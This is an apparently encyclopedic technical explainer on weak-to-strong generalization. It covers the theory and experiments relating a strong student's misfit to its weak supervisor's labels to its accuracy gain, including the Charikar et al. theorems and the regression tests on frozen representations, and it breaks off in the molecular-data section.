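# Student–supervisor misfit as a predictor of weak-to-strong accuracy gain

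## The weak-to-strong experiment and the two quantities compared

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable machine-learning model to become more accurate than the weaker model whose answers it was trained on. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to study a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, so they used a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the future system. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, call the effect both counter-intuitive and common.

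Since 2024, theoretical work has tied the size of the improvement to misfit, the error that the strong model still makes on the weak labels after training. Roughly, the worse the strong model fits its teacher's answers, the more it improves on them. This relationship holds only under certain conditions, which mostly concern how the experimenter trains the strong model.

### The procedure

The experiment needs a task with known correct answers, called the true labels, and two pretrained models of different sizes. A pretrained model is a neural network that has already had general training on large amounts of text or images.

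1. Split the training data in two. Burns and colleagues keep related items together, so that two questions about the same passage never land in different halves.
2. Fine-tune the small model on one half with the true labels. (To fine-tune a pretrained model is to continue its training on a narrower task.) The result is the weak supervisor.
3. Run the supervisor on the other half and record its predictions. These are the weak labels.
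4. Fine-tune the large model on that other half, with the weak labels in place of the true ones. The result is the strong student, which has had no true label for the task at any stage.
5. Test the supervisor and the student on fresh items, against the true labels.

The split matters because a supervisor may reproduce the true labels of the items it trained on, and the student would then train on those true labels. On held-out items, the weak labels contain the mistakes the supervisor really makes. For language tasks, Burns and colleagues use soft labels, which are class probabilities such as 0.8 for "yes" rather than a single chosen class.

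They also make one more run for comparison: they fine-tune the large model on true labels and treat its accuracy as the ceiling. The three accuracies together give the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on true labels.

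On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a much smaller model in the same family, at about the level of GPT-2, typically recovered about half of the gap. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by adding a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions. On reward modeling, where the task is to predict which of two chatbot replies a person prefers, plain training on weak labels recovered only about 10%.

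*Trust Functions* (2026) still describes a persistent gap between students trained on weak labels and students trained on true labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic spent a week tuning four established methods on a chat-preference task and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. A team of AI agents then found methods that reached 0.97 on the same task, though one of the agents' better ideas gave no improvement above noise on a production-scale model. Many of the agents' methods filter, reweight or replace the weak labels, so they fall outside the theory of misfit, which concerns students that simply fit the labels they are given.

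### Representation and head

In a network that classifies or predicts, nearly all the layers turn the input into a vector of numbers, called the representation. The final layer, the head, turns that vector into a prediction. The head is usually linear, meaning it takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and for classification it then converts the sum into a probability. To adapt a language model to yes-or-no questions, Burns and colleagues replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a linear head that has two outputs.

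An experimenter can train only the student's head and keep the pretrained representation frozen, or fine-tune all the student's parameters, which also changes the representation in response to the weak labels.

Whether the student trains only a linear head or fine-tunes the whole network determines what it can fit. A linear head on a fixed vector can produce only a limited family of predictions, which the experimenter knows before training starts. It cannot fit any part of the weak labels outside that family, however long it trains. Full fine-tuning has no such hard limit, and a large network trained for enough steps may come close to reproducing whatever labels it gets.

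Burns and colleagues compared training only a linear head with full fine-tuning on a subset of their language tasks. With true labels, the head alone reached 72% accuracy on average and full fine-tuning reached 82%, so the correct answers were only partly available to a linear head. They then fully fine-tuned on the weak labels and fitted a new head with true labels. This reached 78%, so fine-tuning on the weak labels had changed the representation in a way that made the correct answers more available to a linear head. When they ran the weak-to-strong procedure with both the weak and strong models frozen, the trends were qualitatively similar to those under full fine-tuning, but accuracy was lower.

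Most of the theory covers only students with a frozen representation, while the main results of 2023 come from full fine-tuning. Li and Cai, for instance, include linear heads on a frozen representation in their analysis but exclude nonlinear fine-tuning. They do so because, for a linear head under squared loss, training on a mixture of two sets of labels gives the same mixture of the students trained on each set, and this fails once the layers below the head are also trained.

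### Two losses

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. For tasks with a numerical answer, such as predicting a molecule's solubility, the usual loss is squared error, which is the squared difference between prediction and label, averaged over the items.

For classification it is cross-entropy. With two classes, if the label gives probability *p* to "yes" and the model gives *q*, the cross-entropy is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). It is large when the model puts little probability on a class that the label favours. Cross-entropy has an awkward feature when labels are soft. Suppose the supervisor gives 0.8 and the student copies it exactly. The cross-entropy is still 0.50, since that much uncertainty is already in the label. The remedy is to split it in two:

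cross-entropy = Kullback–Leibler divergence + entropy of the label

Cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy of the target labels, which no student can reduce, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch and is zero for a perfect copy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, therefore measure the distance between student and supervisor in KL divergence. When the student and the supervisor are each compared with the truth, the entropy of the true labels cancels, so the difference in their cross-entropies equals the difference in their KL divergences.

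Squared error is symmetric, but KL divergence depends on the order of the two outputs. If a supervisor assigns probability 0.9 to one of two classes and a student assigns it 0.6, the divergence is 0.23 with the supervisor's output first (forward KL) and 0.31 with the student's first (reverse KL). Mulgund and Pabbaraju prove their result for reverse KL, but people usually train classifiers by minimizing forward KL.

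### Gain, misfit and disagreement

For a test input *x*, write *t*(*x*) for the true answer, *w*(*x*) for the weak supervisor's prediction and *s*(*x*) for the strong student's prediction. Under squared error, an experimenter can measure three things:

supervisor's error = average of (*w*(*x*) − *t*(*x*))²

student's error = average of (*s*(*x*) − *t*(*x*))²

misfit = average of (*s*(*x*) − *w*(*x*))²

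The gain is the supervisor's error minus the student's error, so it is positive when the student improves on its supervisor. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) estimates the supervisor's error, the student's error and the misfit between them on a fresh sample in its synthetic experiments, then plots gain against misfit. The vertical axis is labelled "gain in accuracy", but it shows a difference of squared errors, which is a loss gain. Strictly, an accuracy gain is the share of items the student classifies correctly minus the share the supervisor classifies correctly. Loss can improve without any gain in accuracy. For example, if a supervisor gives wrong answers a probability of 0.99 and its student gives the same answers 0.6, the student has a much lower cross-entropy but has corrected none of them.

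Misfit also needs to be distinguished from disagreement, the share of test items on which student and supervisor predict different classes. Mulgund and Pabbaraju treat the two terms as synonyms in a footnote, but Burns and colleagues compute disagreement by counting items (they report its complement, agreement). In the example of 0.9 against 0.6, both models predict "yes", so the item adds nothing to disagreement, but its KL misfit is well above zero.

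Gain also differs from PGR, as a small image experiment by Burns and colleagues shows. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on the test images. The students were two networks from the DINO family, which is pretrained on images without labels, and only their heads were trained in the experiment.

| Student | Accuracy with weak labels | Accuracy with true labels | Accuracy gain | PGR |
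|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 points | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 points | 41.5% |

The network with the larger gain has the smaller PGR because its ceiling is much higher. Misfit compares the student only with its supervisor, not with the ceiling, so a theory that links misfit to gain need not predict PGR.

### The claim, in two forms

Charikar and colleagues prove, for squared error, that

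gain ≥ misfit

provided that some head on the student's representation reproduces the truth exactly, that the set of available heads contains every weighted average of its members, and that training has found the best possible fit to the weak labels. The proof is a piece of geometry. Beside the theorem they put a simpler principle, that gain and misfit are approximately equal, and they report that in their experiments the two match "more or less exactly".

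The inequality can hold even when the approximate equality fails. Suppose the true answer is 0, the supervisor answers 2, and the student answers 1. The supervisor's squared error is 4 and the student's is 1, so the gain is 3, while the misfit is 1. The inequality holds, but using the misfit to estimate the gain would understate it by a factor of three. The inequality is enough to guarantee a minimum improvement, but it is a weak forecast of the actual improvement, which is why forecasting depends on the approximate equality.

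If the student answers 3 instead of 1, the misfit is again 1, but the student's error is 9 and the gain is −5. Misfit measures how far the student has moved from its supervisor, not whether it has moved towards the truth. The conditions of the theorem have to rule out movement away from the truth, and how closely real training meets those conditions is an empirical question.

Even so, the claim is strange, because it equates the gain with the misfit left after training, and training on weak labels works by reducing misfit. If training succeeded completely, the student would copy the supervisor exactly and the gain would be zero. Burns and colleagues point out that plain fitting of the weak labels should produce this result, a PGR of 0, given unlimited data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the puzzle in similar terms and groups the existing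 explanations by what keeps the student from copying: a difference in capacity between student and supervisor, heavier regularization (a penalty or constraint that keeps the fit simple), or stopping training early.

Charikar and colleagues explain this by interpreting misfit as the part of the supervisor's knowledge that is wrong and that the student does not learn. This is plausible if the student's representation can express the truth simply but not the supervisor's mistakes. The interpretation fails when the student also doesn't fit something the supervisor got right. It also applies only to the misfit that remains at the best fit, since a student trained for only a few steps may have a very large misfit and no gain.

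Misfit is appealing in practice because it can be computed without true labels, from the supervisor's and the student's predictions on the same inputs. Burns and colleagues had in mind a situation where people cannot check the answers, so a measure of improvement that needs no answer key would be very useful. Charikar and colleagues propose using misfit to predict how far a student will surpass its supervisor and to choose among several supervisors. However, their rule for choosing is to pick the supervisor with the smallest difference between its true error and the misfit, and computing the true error requires true labels. Li and Cai prove that unlabeled data do not, in general, determine even whether the gain is positive.

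## Why gain should match misfit when only the head is trained

Under squared error, a few lines of algebra connect gain and misfit for every student, whatever the training method. Write *t* for the true answer to an input, *w* for the supervisor's prediction and *s* for the student's prediction, as above. The supervisor's mistake is the student's mistake minus the student's departure from the supervisor:

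*w* − *t* = (*s* − *t*) − (*s* − *w*)

Squaring both sides gives

(*w* − *t*)² = (*s* − *t*)² + (*s* − *w*)² − 2(*s* − *t*)(*s* − *w*)

Now average over all inputs. The left side becomes the supervisor's error, and the first two terms on the right become the student's error and the misfit. Subtracting the student's error from both sides leaves

gain = misfit − 2 × average of (*s* − *t*)(*s* − *w*)

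This is true of any three functions, so it requires no assumptions about the models or the data. Whether gain matches misfit depends entirely on the sign and size of the last average, the cross term.

In the earlier example, where the truth is 0 and the supervisor answers 2, the cross term is −1 for the student that answers 1 and 3 for the student that answers 3. The term is negative when the student's answer lies between the truth and the supervisor's answer, and positive when it lies outside that range.

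With many inputs, a better picture is a triangle whose corners are the truth, the supervisor and the student. The squared distance between two corners is the average squared difference between their predictions. The identity is then the law of cosines, and the sign of the cross term depends on the angle at the student's corner. If it is a right angle, the cross term is zero and gain equals misfit, as in Pythagoras' theorem. If it is obtuse, gain is larger than misfit, and if it is acute, gain is smaller. Mulgund and Pabbaraju similarly use a generalized law of cosines to extend the theory to cross-entropy.

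By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the cross term's magnitude is at most the square root of (student's error × misfit). If the student's error is 0.01 and the misfit is 1, the cross term lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the gain lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Gain is therefore close to misfit whenever the student is nearly perfect, even if it was never trained on the weak labels. A match is evidence for the theory only when the student still makes sizeable errors.

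### The projection proof

Charikar and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that the cross term cannot be positive if the student's heads form a convex class, the truth is realizable, and training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

The student's class is the set of prediction functions that its heads can produce from the frozen representation. The class is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Linear heads give a convex class, because 30% of one linear function plus 70% of another is also a linear function. The truth *t* is realizable if it belongs to the class. Geometrically, the best fit *s* is the projection of the supervisor *w* onto the class, meaning the member nearest to *w*.

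The proof compares the student with a function slightly closer to the truth:

1. Start at *s* and move a fraction λ of the way towards *t*, where λ is between 0 and 1. The result, *s* + λ(*t* − *s*), is a weighted average of *s* and *t*. Both are members of the class, so by convexity this function is a member too.
2. Its misfit is at least as large as that of *s*, because *s* has the smallest misfit in the class.
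3. Expanding the square shows that its misfit equals the misfit of *s*, minus 2λ × the cross term, plus λ² × the student's error.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together imply that the cross term is at most λ/2 × the student's error. This is true for every λ, however small, so the cross term is zero or negative.

The identity then implies that the gain is at least the misfit. If the cross term were positive, a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor, so *s* would not be the best fit to the supervisor's labels. Charikar and colleagues describe misfit under these premises as always "in the correct direction".

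The proof allows the supervisor to be any function and places no condition on the size of either model. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, object that earlier misfit-based analyses often assume realizability without explaining why the effect usually needs a larger student. Theorem 1 counts a model as strong if a head can recover the truth from its representation, so a small network with a suitable representation would qualify.

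A richer representation makes realizability more likely, but it also lets the student fit more of the supervisor's mistakes. If the class contains both the supervisor and the truth, the best fit is an exact copy of the supervisor, and gain and misfit are both zero.

### Why the points fall on the line

Theorem 1 gives only a minimum for the gain, yet Charikar and colleagues report that gain and misfit match almost exactly in their experiments. The explanation is that they mostly train linear heads, with no limit on the weights. Such a head can move from *s* towards the truth, and it can equally move the opposite way, to *s* − λ(*t* − *s*). Repeating the proof in that direction shows that the cross term is also zero or positive. It must therefore be exactly zero, and

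gain = misfit

As in any least-squares regression, the residual *w* − *s* of the best linear fit has an average product of zero with every feature the head can use, and therefore with any linear combination of those features, including *s* − *t*.

The gain can exceed the misfit when the student's function class has a boundary. Suppose a student can multiply one feature *u*, with mean 0 and variance 1, by any coefficient from 0 to 1. The supervisor predicts 1.5*u* and the truth is 0.6*u*. The student's closest fit to the supervisor is *u*, so the misfit is 0.5² = 0.25. The supervisor's error is 0.9² = 0.81 and the student's is 0.4² = 0.16, so the gain is 0.65. Without the limit on the coefficient, the student would have copied the supervisor's overestimate, and both gain and misfit would have been zero.

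In the linear case, Li and Cai split the supervisor's error into two parts. The student reproduces in full any error it can express and filters out the rest. When the truth is realizable, the misfit and the gain both equal the filtered part. The misfit therefore does not measure the errors the student has inherited. Two students with a misfit of 0.64 have the same gain, but one may be perfect and the other very inaccurate.

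### Theorem 2: an approximate truth and a finite sample

Real students only approximately satisfy realizability and exact minimization. In Theorem 2, Charikar and colleagues keep convexity and relax both of the others. Let ε be the error, measured against the truth, of the best head in the class. Let *n* be the number of items with weak labels. If all the predictions stay within fixed limits, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

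gain ≥ misfit − O(√ε) − O((*C*/*n*)^¼) − O((log(1/δ)/*n*)^¼)

Here *C* is a constant that grows with the complexity of the class, and O(·) denotes an upper bound up to a constant factor. The theorem does not specify the constants, so an experimenter cannot use it to calculate how far below the misfit a particular gain may fall.

The √ε term comes from a detour. The truth is no longer in the class, but its best approximation is, so the argument of Theorem 1 works with that approximation in place of the truth. Charikar and colleagues then use the triangle inequality to get back to the truth itself. In their proof, the cost of this detour is

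2ε + 2√(ε × supervisor's error) + 2√(ε × *A*)

where *A* is the average squared difference between the exactly fitted student and the best approximation. The square roots matter when ε is small, since an ε of 0.01 has a square root of 0.1.

The terms with *n* come from fitting a sample instead of the whole population. The head that fits *n* items best has a population misfit that exceeds the minimum by an amount of order 1/√*n*. Because the class is convex, a head whose misfit is *h* above the minimum lies within an average squared distance *h* of the exact projection. That distance can raise the student's error above the projection's by up to *h* + 2√(projection's error × *h*). If the exact projection has an error of 0.25 and *h* is 0.01, the increase can be as large as 0.11. Since *h* is of order 1/√*n*, its square root gives the fourth root in the theorem. Halving the fourth-root term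 requires 16 times as many items.

The misfit in both theorems is an average over the whole population, so an experimenter has to estimate it on inputs that were not used for training. A linear head with 768 weights can usually fit 500 training labels exactly, which gives a misfit of zero on those items regardless of the misfit on other inputs.

The error terms can be large in practice. On ESOL, a dataset of molecules and their solubility in water, Charikar and colleagues subtracted the misfit from the supervisor's error to get the highest student error that Theorem 1 would allow without the error terms. For their largest supervisor, this limit was −0.89, averaged over three splits of the data. A squared error cannot be negative, and the student's actual error was 1.39. Charikar and colleagues conclude that the error terms are "non-negligible" there.

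### Convexity

Convexity is the only premise that the experimenter can guarantee by design. The set of linear heads is convex, and it remains convex when the overall size of the weights is capped.

Convexity matters because step 1 of the proof needs the function between *s* and *t* to be available to the student. Suppose a student can answer only 0 or 3 on an item, the truth is 0 and the supervisor answers 1.6. The student picks 3 because it is nearer to 1.6, even though the true answer is available. With squared error, the misfit is 1.96, the supervisor's error is 2.56 and the student's error is 9, so the gain is −6.44. If the student could give any answer between 0 and 3, it would copy the 1.6, and both gain and misfit would be zero.

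The set of ordinary classifiers isn't convex either. A linear head for two classes passes its weighted sum through the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The average of two steep S-curves, one centred at −2 and the other at +2, has a flat stretch at 0.5 between the two centres. No single S-curve has that shape, so the average lies outside the set. Xu and colleagues point out that softmax, the usual way of turning scores into class probabilities, breaks convexity in the same way. Mulgund and Pabbaraju avoid this problem by training weighted averages of many heads, and Xu and colleagues prove a version of the inequality that doesn't require convexity.

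Convexity is sufficient for the theorem, but the relation between gain and misfit may hold without it. Charikar and colleagues repeated one of their synthetic experiments with a nonlinear function (tanh, ReLU or sigmoid) after the linear head, which makes the class non-convex. Gain still followed misfit closely with all three functions. This is unsurprising, because gain is close to misfit whenever the cross term in the identity is near zero, which is possible but not guaranteed for a non-convex class.

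### Realizability

When the truth is not realizable, an unrestricted linear head still makes *w* − *s* uncorrelated with everything the student can express, including *s* itself. Only the truth then remains in the cross term, and the identity becomes

gain = misfit − 2 × average of *t* × (*w* − *s*)

Li and Cai derive this formula for students that are exact projections. Here *w* − *s* is the part of the weak labels that the student did not fit. If that part is pure error, its average product with the truth is zero and the gain equals the misfit. The gain is smaller if that part contains correct information, because the student has lost it.

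A small example shows how much smaller. Let *u* and *v* be independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the average of *u*² and of *v*² is 1 and the average of *uv* is 0. The supervisor predicts

*w* = 1.5*u* + 0.8*v*

and the student's representation contains only *u*. The student's best fit is *s* = 1.5*u*, and it leaves out 0.8*v*. The misfit is 0.8² = 0.64, and nothing about the truth has entered the calculation so far. The gain depends on how much *v* the truth contains:

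| Truth | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*u* − 0.4*v* | 1.69 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 2*u* | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2*u* + 0.4*v* | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 2*u* + 0.8*v* | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.64 | −0.64 |

When the truth is 2*u*, the student can express it, and the supervisor's use of *v* is entirely a mistake. The student drops *v*, so the gain equals the misfit. When the truth is 2*u* + 0.4*v*, the supervisor gives *v* twice the proper weight. Leaving *v* out is equally harmful, so the gain is zero. When the truth is 2*u* + 0.8*v*, the supervisor weights *v* correctly and the student loses correct information by dropping it, so the gain is minus the misfit. In the top row, the supervisor has the sign of *v* wrong, and the gain is twice the misfit.

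The supervisor, the student and the data on *u* and *v* are the same in every row, so telling the rows apart requires true labels. Li and Cai use cases like these to show that unlabeled data do not in general determine the sign of the gain.

In all four rows, the student also inherits the supervisor's underestimate of *u*. This adds 0.25 to both errors, so it cancels out of the gain.

Realizability is sufficient for gain to equal misfit, but not necessary. Suppose the truth is 2*u* + 0.4*z*, where *z* is a third independent feature, also with mean 0 and variance 1, that neither model uses. No head on the student's representation can reproduce this truth, but the leftover 0.8*v* is independent of *z*, so the gain is still 0.64. The relation weakens when the supervisor captures a part of the truth that the student cannot.

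For an unrestricted linear head, the formula also gives a sharper guarantee than Theorem 2. Only the part of the truth outside the class contributes to the average of *t* × (*w* − *s*), and the average square of that part is ε. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the gain must lie between

misfit − 2√(ε × misfit) and misfit + 2√(ε × misfit)

An exactly fitted student therefore improves on its supervisor whenever the misfit is more than four times ε. The third row of the table is exactly at this threshold, since ε is 0.4² = 0.16 and the misfit is 0.64. Theorem 2 is looser because its proof covers any convex class. In the fourth row, using the best approximation as an intermediate step adds an error term of 2.88, so the proof guarantees only a gain above −2.24, while the real gain is −0.64.

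Even a small ε can make the gain differ considerably from the misfit. With a misfit of 0.64 and an ε of 0.01, the gain can be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.80. As the misfit grows, the interval becomes narrower relative to it, so the gain should match the misfit most reliably where student and supervisor differ most, provided that the student's representation captures nearly all of the truth.

Whether realizability holds has to be tested experimentally, and measuring ε requires true labels. On the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, a linear head performed worse than full fine-tuning even with true labels, which suggests that realizability often fails. That comparison used classification accuracy rather than squared error, so ε can't be calculated from it.

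### Exact minimization

Experimenters often don't fit the weak labels as closely as they could. They may penalize large weights (ridge regression) or stop training early. Li and Cai study methods in which the student's predictions depend linearly on the labels, including ridge regression and early-stopped gradient descent with fixed settings. They prove that, among these methods, the cross term between inherited error and the student's own bias vanishes for every truth and every supervisor only if the learner is an exact projection.

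Their counterexample is a student that outputs half of each label it receives. Suppose the true answer is 1. If the supervisor also answers 1, the student answers 0.5, so the misfit is 0.25 and the gain is −0.25, even though the class contains the truth. If the supervisor overshoots and answers 2, halving the label corrects the error, and the gain and misfit both equal 1.

This failure can also be seen as a failure of realizability. A ridge fit is equivalent to an exact fit within a smaller class, containing only heads whose weights are no larger overall than the fitted head's. This class is convex, so gain is at least misfit if the class contains the truth. When the supervisor outputs 1, the fitted weight is 0.5, so the class excludes the true weight of 1. When the supervisor outputs 2, the fitted weight is 1, and the class just includes the true weight.

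Early stopping can be the only source of the gain. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analyze two-layer networks with a fixed random first layer, so only the output weights are trained. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons and is as accurate as that number allows. The student has infinitely many neurons, starts by predicting 0 for every input, and trains on the supervisor's predictions by gradient flow, a continuous version of gradient descent. Given unlimited training time, the student copies the supervisor exactly and therefore has the same error.

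Misfit and gain can differ widely before training ends. Oliveira and Paquette scale the truth so that its average square is 1. The student starts by predicting 0 everywhere, so its error is 1. If the supervisor's error is 0.01, the gain at the start is −0.99. The misfit is then the average square of the supervisor's predictions, which is 0.99. At the end of training, misfit and gain are both 0.

Stopping training at a well-chosen time between these two points reduces the student's error to roughly the square of the supervisor's. Oliveira and Paquette derive this for ReLU networks and true functions with a single level of complexity (one degree of spherical harmonic). They assume that formulas derived for Gaussian features also describe the actual networks, and they support this assumption with simulations. If the supervisor's error is 0.01 and the student's is exactly its square, 0.0001,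 the gain is 0.0099 and the misfit must lie between 0.0081 and 0.0121.

Gain and misfit are close at that moment because the student is nearly perfect, and by Cauchy–Schwarz their difference is then small. The student has not reached the projection, and further training would bring it back to the supervisor. Over the whole run, the misfit falls steadily from 0.99 to 0, while the gain starts far below zero, rises above it and returns to zero. The misfit of a student stopped at an arbitrary point therefore does not indicate the size of its gain, or even whether the gain is positive.

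## Regression tests on frozen representations

Charikar and colleagues tested whether gain matches misfit on synthetic functions, molecular properties, and scores for pieces of writing. Every test used regression with squared error. Except in one variation with nonlinear heads, they trained only linear heads on frozen representations, the setting where the theory should work best.

| Data | Student | Supervisors | Each point in a plot |
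|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic functions | 8-layer network, or the target network itself | a 2-layer network | one of 100 tasks |
| Essays, 6 rubrics | BERT, 110 million parameters | 16 smaller BERT models | one supervisor |
| French reviews | CamemBERT-large, 335 million parameters | 8 smaller French models | one supervisor |
| Molecules, 3 datasets | MolBERT, 12 layers, width 768 | 8 networks with 2 layers, widths 8 to 96 | one supervisor on one of 3 data splits |

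### Synthetic functions

With synthetic data, the experimenter knows the truth exactly and controls how good each representation is. The experiment has five steps:

1. Create a target network with 5 layers and random weights. It turns an input of 8 random numbers into a vector of 16 numbers. A task is a random weighted sum of those 16 numbers, and the sum is the true answer.
2. Train two networks to imitate the target network, using 10 tasks with 2,000 inputs each. The 2-layer network becomes the supervisor's representation and the 8-layer network becomes the student's. Freeze both.
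3. Draw 100 new tasks. For each one, train a linear head on the supervisor's representation with 2,000 true answers.
4. Let the supervisor label 2,000 fresh inputs, and train a linear head on the student's representation with those labels.
5. Estimate the supervisor's error, the student's error and the misfit on another 2,000 inputs.

Charikar and colleagues ran three versions of this test. In the realizable version, the student's representation is the target network itself, so some head reproduces the truth exactly. In the pretrained version, both representations come from step 2. In the perturbed version, both are copies of the target network with random noise added to every weight, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for the student and 0.05 for the supervisor.

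Gain and misfit agreed closely in all three versions. Misfit reached about 0.35 in the realizable version and about 0.30 in the other two.

The realizable version was almost certain to succeed, because its student meets the conditions under which gain equals misfit exactly. Its head also gets very close to the exact fit, since it has only 16 weights and trains on 2,000 labels. By the usual rule for least squares, fitting a sample instead of the whole population adds an error of about 16/2,000 of the misfit, or 0.8%. The result therefore mainly confirms that the code and the optimizer work.

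The pretrained version is more informative. Its 10 pretraining tasks are weighted sums of the target's 16 outputs, so they directly constrain at most 10 of 16 directions. The 100 new tasks use all 16, so a head on the learned representation may not be able to reproduce them. Gain still matched misfit, so the part of the weak labels the student failed to fit must have had almost no correlation with the truth.

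The plots show gain and misfit but not the student's own error, so they don't rule out the uninformative case of a nearly perfect student. Charikar and colleagues also used a single random seed for all the synthetic runs, and the 100 tasks in a plot share one pair of representations. The close match is therefore good evidence about new tasks for that pair but weak evidence about newly pretrained pairs. Their public notebook covers only the realizable version.

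### Nonlinear heads

The test with non-convex heads, mentioned in the previous section, used the pretrained version. Misfit was at most about 0.35 with ReLU, 0.07 with tanh and 0.01 with sigmoid.

Calculus explains why gain should still follow misfit when a smooth nonlinear function is applied after the linear head, provided the student is already near the truth. The student's output is φ(score), where φ is that function and the score is linear in the representation.

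1. At the best fit, a tiny change to any weight leaves the misfit unchanged. Such a change alters the output by φ′(score) times a linear function of the representation, where φ′ is the slope of φ.
2. The unfitted part of the weak labels, *w* − *s*, therefore has an average product of zero with every function of that form.
3. Suppose the truth is φ of another linear score, close to the student's. Then *t* − *s* is approximately a function of that form too.
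4. The cross term is therefore approximately zero, and gain is approximately equal to misfit.

The approximation gets worse as the student's scores move away from the true ones, because φ curves between them. The argument doesn't apply to the earlier example of a student that can answer only 0 or 3, since that student cannot make small changes. The three experiments thus support the relation when the head is nonlinear but smooth or nearly smooth and the misfit is moderate. They don't show that convexity is unnecessary in general.

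### Swapped roles

Charikar and colleagues also reversed the roles, making the 8-layer network the supervisor and the 2-layer network the student. In the perturbed version, they gave the smaller noise to the supervisor. The plots became mirror images of the originals. Where the misfit was 0.3, the gain was about −0.3, and in the worst cases the student's error exceeded its supervisor's by about 0.7 or 0.8.

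The identity from the previous section explains this if it is written in terms of the mistakes that the two models share. Define the overlap as the average of (*s* − *t*)(*w* − *t*), the student's mistake times the supervisor's mistake. Then

gain = misfit − 2 × (student's error − overlap)

If the projection is exact and the truth is realizable, all of the student's mistakes come from the supervisor, so the overlap equals the student's error and the gain equals the misfit. With a nearly perfect supervisor, the overlap is about zero because there are almost no mistakes to share, and the misfit is about equal to the student's error because the supervisor's labels are nearly the true labels. The formula then gives a gain of about misfit − 2 × misfit = −misfit.

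The loss doesn't contradict any theorem. The 2-layer representation cannot express the true function, so realizability doesn't hold, and the error terms of Theorem 2 are large enough to allow for the loss.

The next experiment is a bigger problem for using misfit as a forecast. Charikar and colleagues restored the original roles, with the 2-layer network as supervisor and the 8-layer network as student, but pretrained both representations on only 1,250 examples (5 tasks with 250 inputs each) instead of 20,000. They kept 2,000 inputs for each head, so the shortage affected only the representations. The student again did worse than its supervisor, by a margin that again grew with the misfit.

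They attribute this to a simple network learning a better representation than a complex one when data are scarce. They conclude that "weak" and "strong" should depend on the quality of the representation, not the size of the network.

Misfit and gain mirror each other less closely in this experiment. The misfit reaches about 0.5, while the accuracy loss reaches only about 0.3. The identity predicts this difference when the supervisor also makes mistakes. For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's error is 0.4, and their mistakes are unrelated, so that the overlap is zero, then the misfit is 0.5 and the gain is −0.3.

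An experimenter who assigned the roles by network size would have expected all of these students to improve on their supervisors. A misfit of 0.3 accompanies a gain of 0.3 in the original experiment and a loss in this one, so experimenters can use misfit to predict the gain only if they already know that the student's representation is better for the task than the supervisor's.

### Essays and reviews

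For the essay experiment, Charikar and colleagues used data from a 2022 competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. The essays are by students in grades 8 to 12 who are learning English. Each essay is scored from 1 to 5 on six rubrics: cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions. Each rubric is a separate regression task, with 70% of the essays for training and 30% for testing.

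The student is a standard BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. The supervisors are 16 smaller pretrained BERT models, one for each combination of four widths (128 to 768) and four depths (2 to 8 layers).

Charikar and colleagues report that these plots largely follow the same trend as the others. Gain does rise with misfit, but it is noticeably smaller. On each rubric, the gain axis ends at 50% to 70% of the value where the misfit axis ends:

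| Rubric | Misfit axis ends at | Gain axis ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| Syntax | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Vocabulary | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Phraseology | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| Grammar | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Conventions | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Judging by the ends of the axes, which are only a rough guide to the largest values, the largest misfits are roughly 1.4 to 2 times the gain. For the essays, misfit therefore indicates which students improve most but is a poor estimate of how much they improve.

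One possible cause is that the larger supervisors are not very weak. The largest has the same width as the student and two thirds as many layers, so it may capture parts of the true score that the student's representation misses. Another possible cause is that the student's head has 768 weights, many more than in the synthetic experiments, so sampling error has a larger effect.

The second text experiment uses French reviews of public services from Google Maps and Trustpilot, with scores from 0 to 4. The student is CamemBERT-large, a French language model with 335 million parameters. The eight supervisors are smaller models from the CamemBERT family and FlauBERT, another family of French models. The gain again rises with the misfit, and both axes of the plot extend to 70.

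These numbers are strange for a scale from 0 to 4. If they are average squared errors in points, a misfit of 70 means that student and supervisor typically differ by more than 8 points. The gain cannot exceed the supervisor's error, so a gain near 70 requires a supervisor error at least that large. A model that answered 2 for every review would have an error of at most 4. Either some supervisors gave answers far outside the scale, or the plotted quantity is in some other unit. If the supervisors did answer far outside the scale, the experiment shows that a student can discard extremely wrong labels, which is much easier than improving on a competent supervisor.

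### Molecules

The molecular experiments use three datasets. ESOL records how well molecules dissolve in water, FreeSolv records the energy change when a molecule moves from gas into water, and Lipop records how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water. Each dataset has three different splits into training, validation and test data.

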